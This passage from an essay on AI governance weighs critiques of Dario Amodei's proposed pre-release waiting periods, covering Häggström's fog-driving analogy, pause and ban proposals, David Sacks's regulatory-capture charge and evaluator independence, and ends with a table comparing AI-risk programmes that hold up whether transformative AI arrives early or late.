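The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about Amodei's September essay. He compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 when the driver needed to stop. After reading about the 14-day waits, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised the 50 to 85. Even if six more generations of Claude were still to come, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would total only 84 days.

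His comparison also shows when slowing down is enough. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, with a driver who takes a second to react, needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 63 metres from 85 and 28 metres from 50. If the driver can see 40 metres ahead, slowing to 50 avoids the canyon but slowing to 85 does not. If the driver can see only a metre ahead, nearly any speed is too fast. Amodei thinks that tests and evaluators let companies see far enough ahead to keep moving, but Häggström doesn't.

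Lifland also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If negotiation failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the world would lose AI's benefits. Mowshowitz thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and would like Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country.

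Others want a permanent ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would make it less urgent to predict when the change will happen, but only if it covered every country able to build such a system.

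### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, attacked the November plan from the other side. He called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that testing and evaluation are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models can't.

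The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the income of a company earning $50 billion and half the income of one earning $100 million. But the effect depends on who has to comply. The waiting period applies only to models that are much stronger than earlier ones, so it wouldn't cover a start-up that adapts small models for offices. Chan and colleagues would likewise reserve the strictest reporting and auditing rules for companies at the frontier of automated AI research or above some threshold of ability. The charge is stronger against a law that requires the same tests of everyone.

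The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that the evaluators are not independent enough. METR gets part of its money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This is a conflict of interest, although METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reporting and published findings that raised alarm about the company. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider funding outside evaluators, which could reduce such ties.

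Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes a simpler objection that Sacks had made in September. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are the frontier", so if their unreleased models frighten them, they can slow down without anyone's permission. He also thought they had commercial reasons to do so, since they could face huge damages claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

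Anthropic has slowed down without permission, but only for 14 days, while it recommends 60 to 90 for everyone. Sacks could take the gap as evidence that the company doesn't mean what it says. Amodei could reply that a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, which is why he wants a law. The gap fits both explanations, so we can't tell from it which is right. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay by VandeHei and Allen's count, there was a voluntary accord at the White House but no new laws.

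### Plans that survive an early or a late arrival

A planner who can't choose between dates can look for a plan that works for several of them. Mowshowitz wrote in November that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than the world may have, or if it assumes that everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback in case it doesn't.

The objection to such plans is that they are rarely the best for any particular date. Suppose a government can choose among three programmes for reducing the loss from a badly handled transition:

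| Programme | Loss averted if the change comes early | Loss averted if it comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures only | 40% | 5% |
| Long-term research only | 2% | 50% |
| A mixture | 25% | 35% |

The mixture is best on average if the chance of an early arrival is between about 40% and 67%. Someone who is confident that the change is decades away should choose the research, and someone who is sure it is coming next year should choose the emergency measures, but either would have almost no protection if wrong. A planner who doesn't trust any of the published probabilities has good reason to accept the mixture's lower average in return for never doing worse than 25%.

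This assumes that some emergency measures would avert a large share of the loss. Mowshowitz had not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, and he concluded that people need more time.
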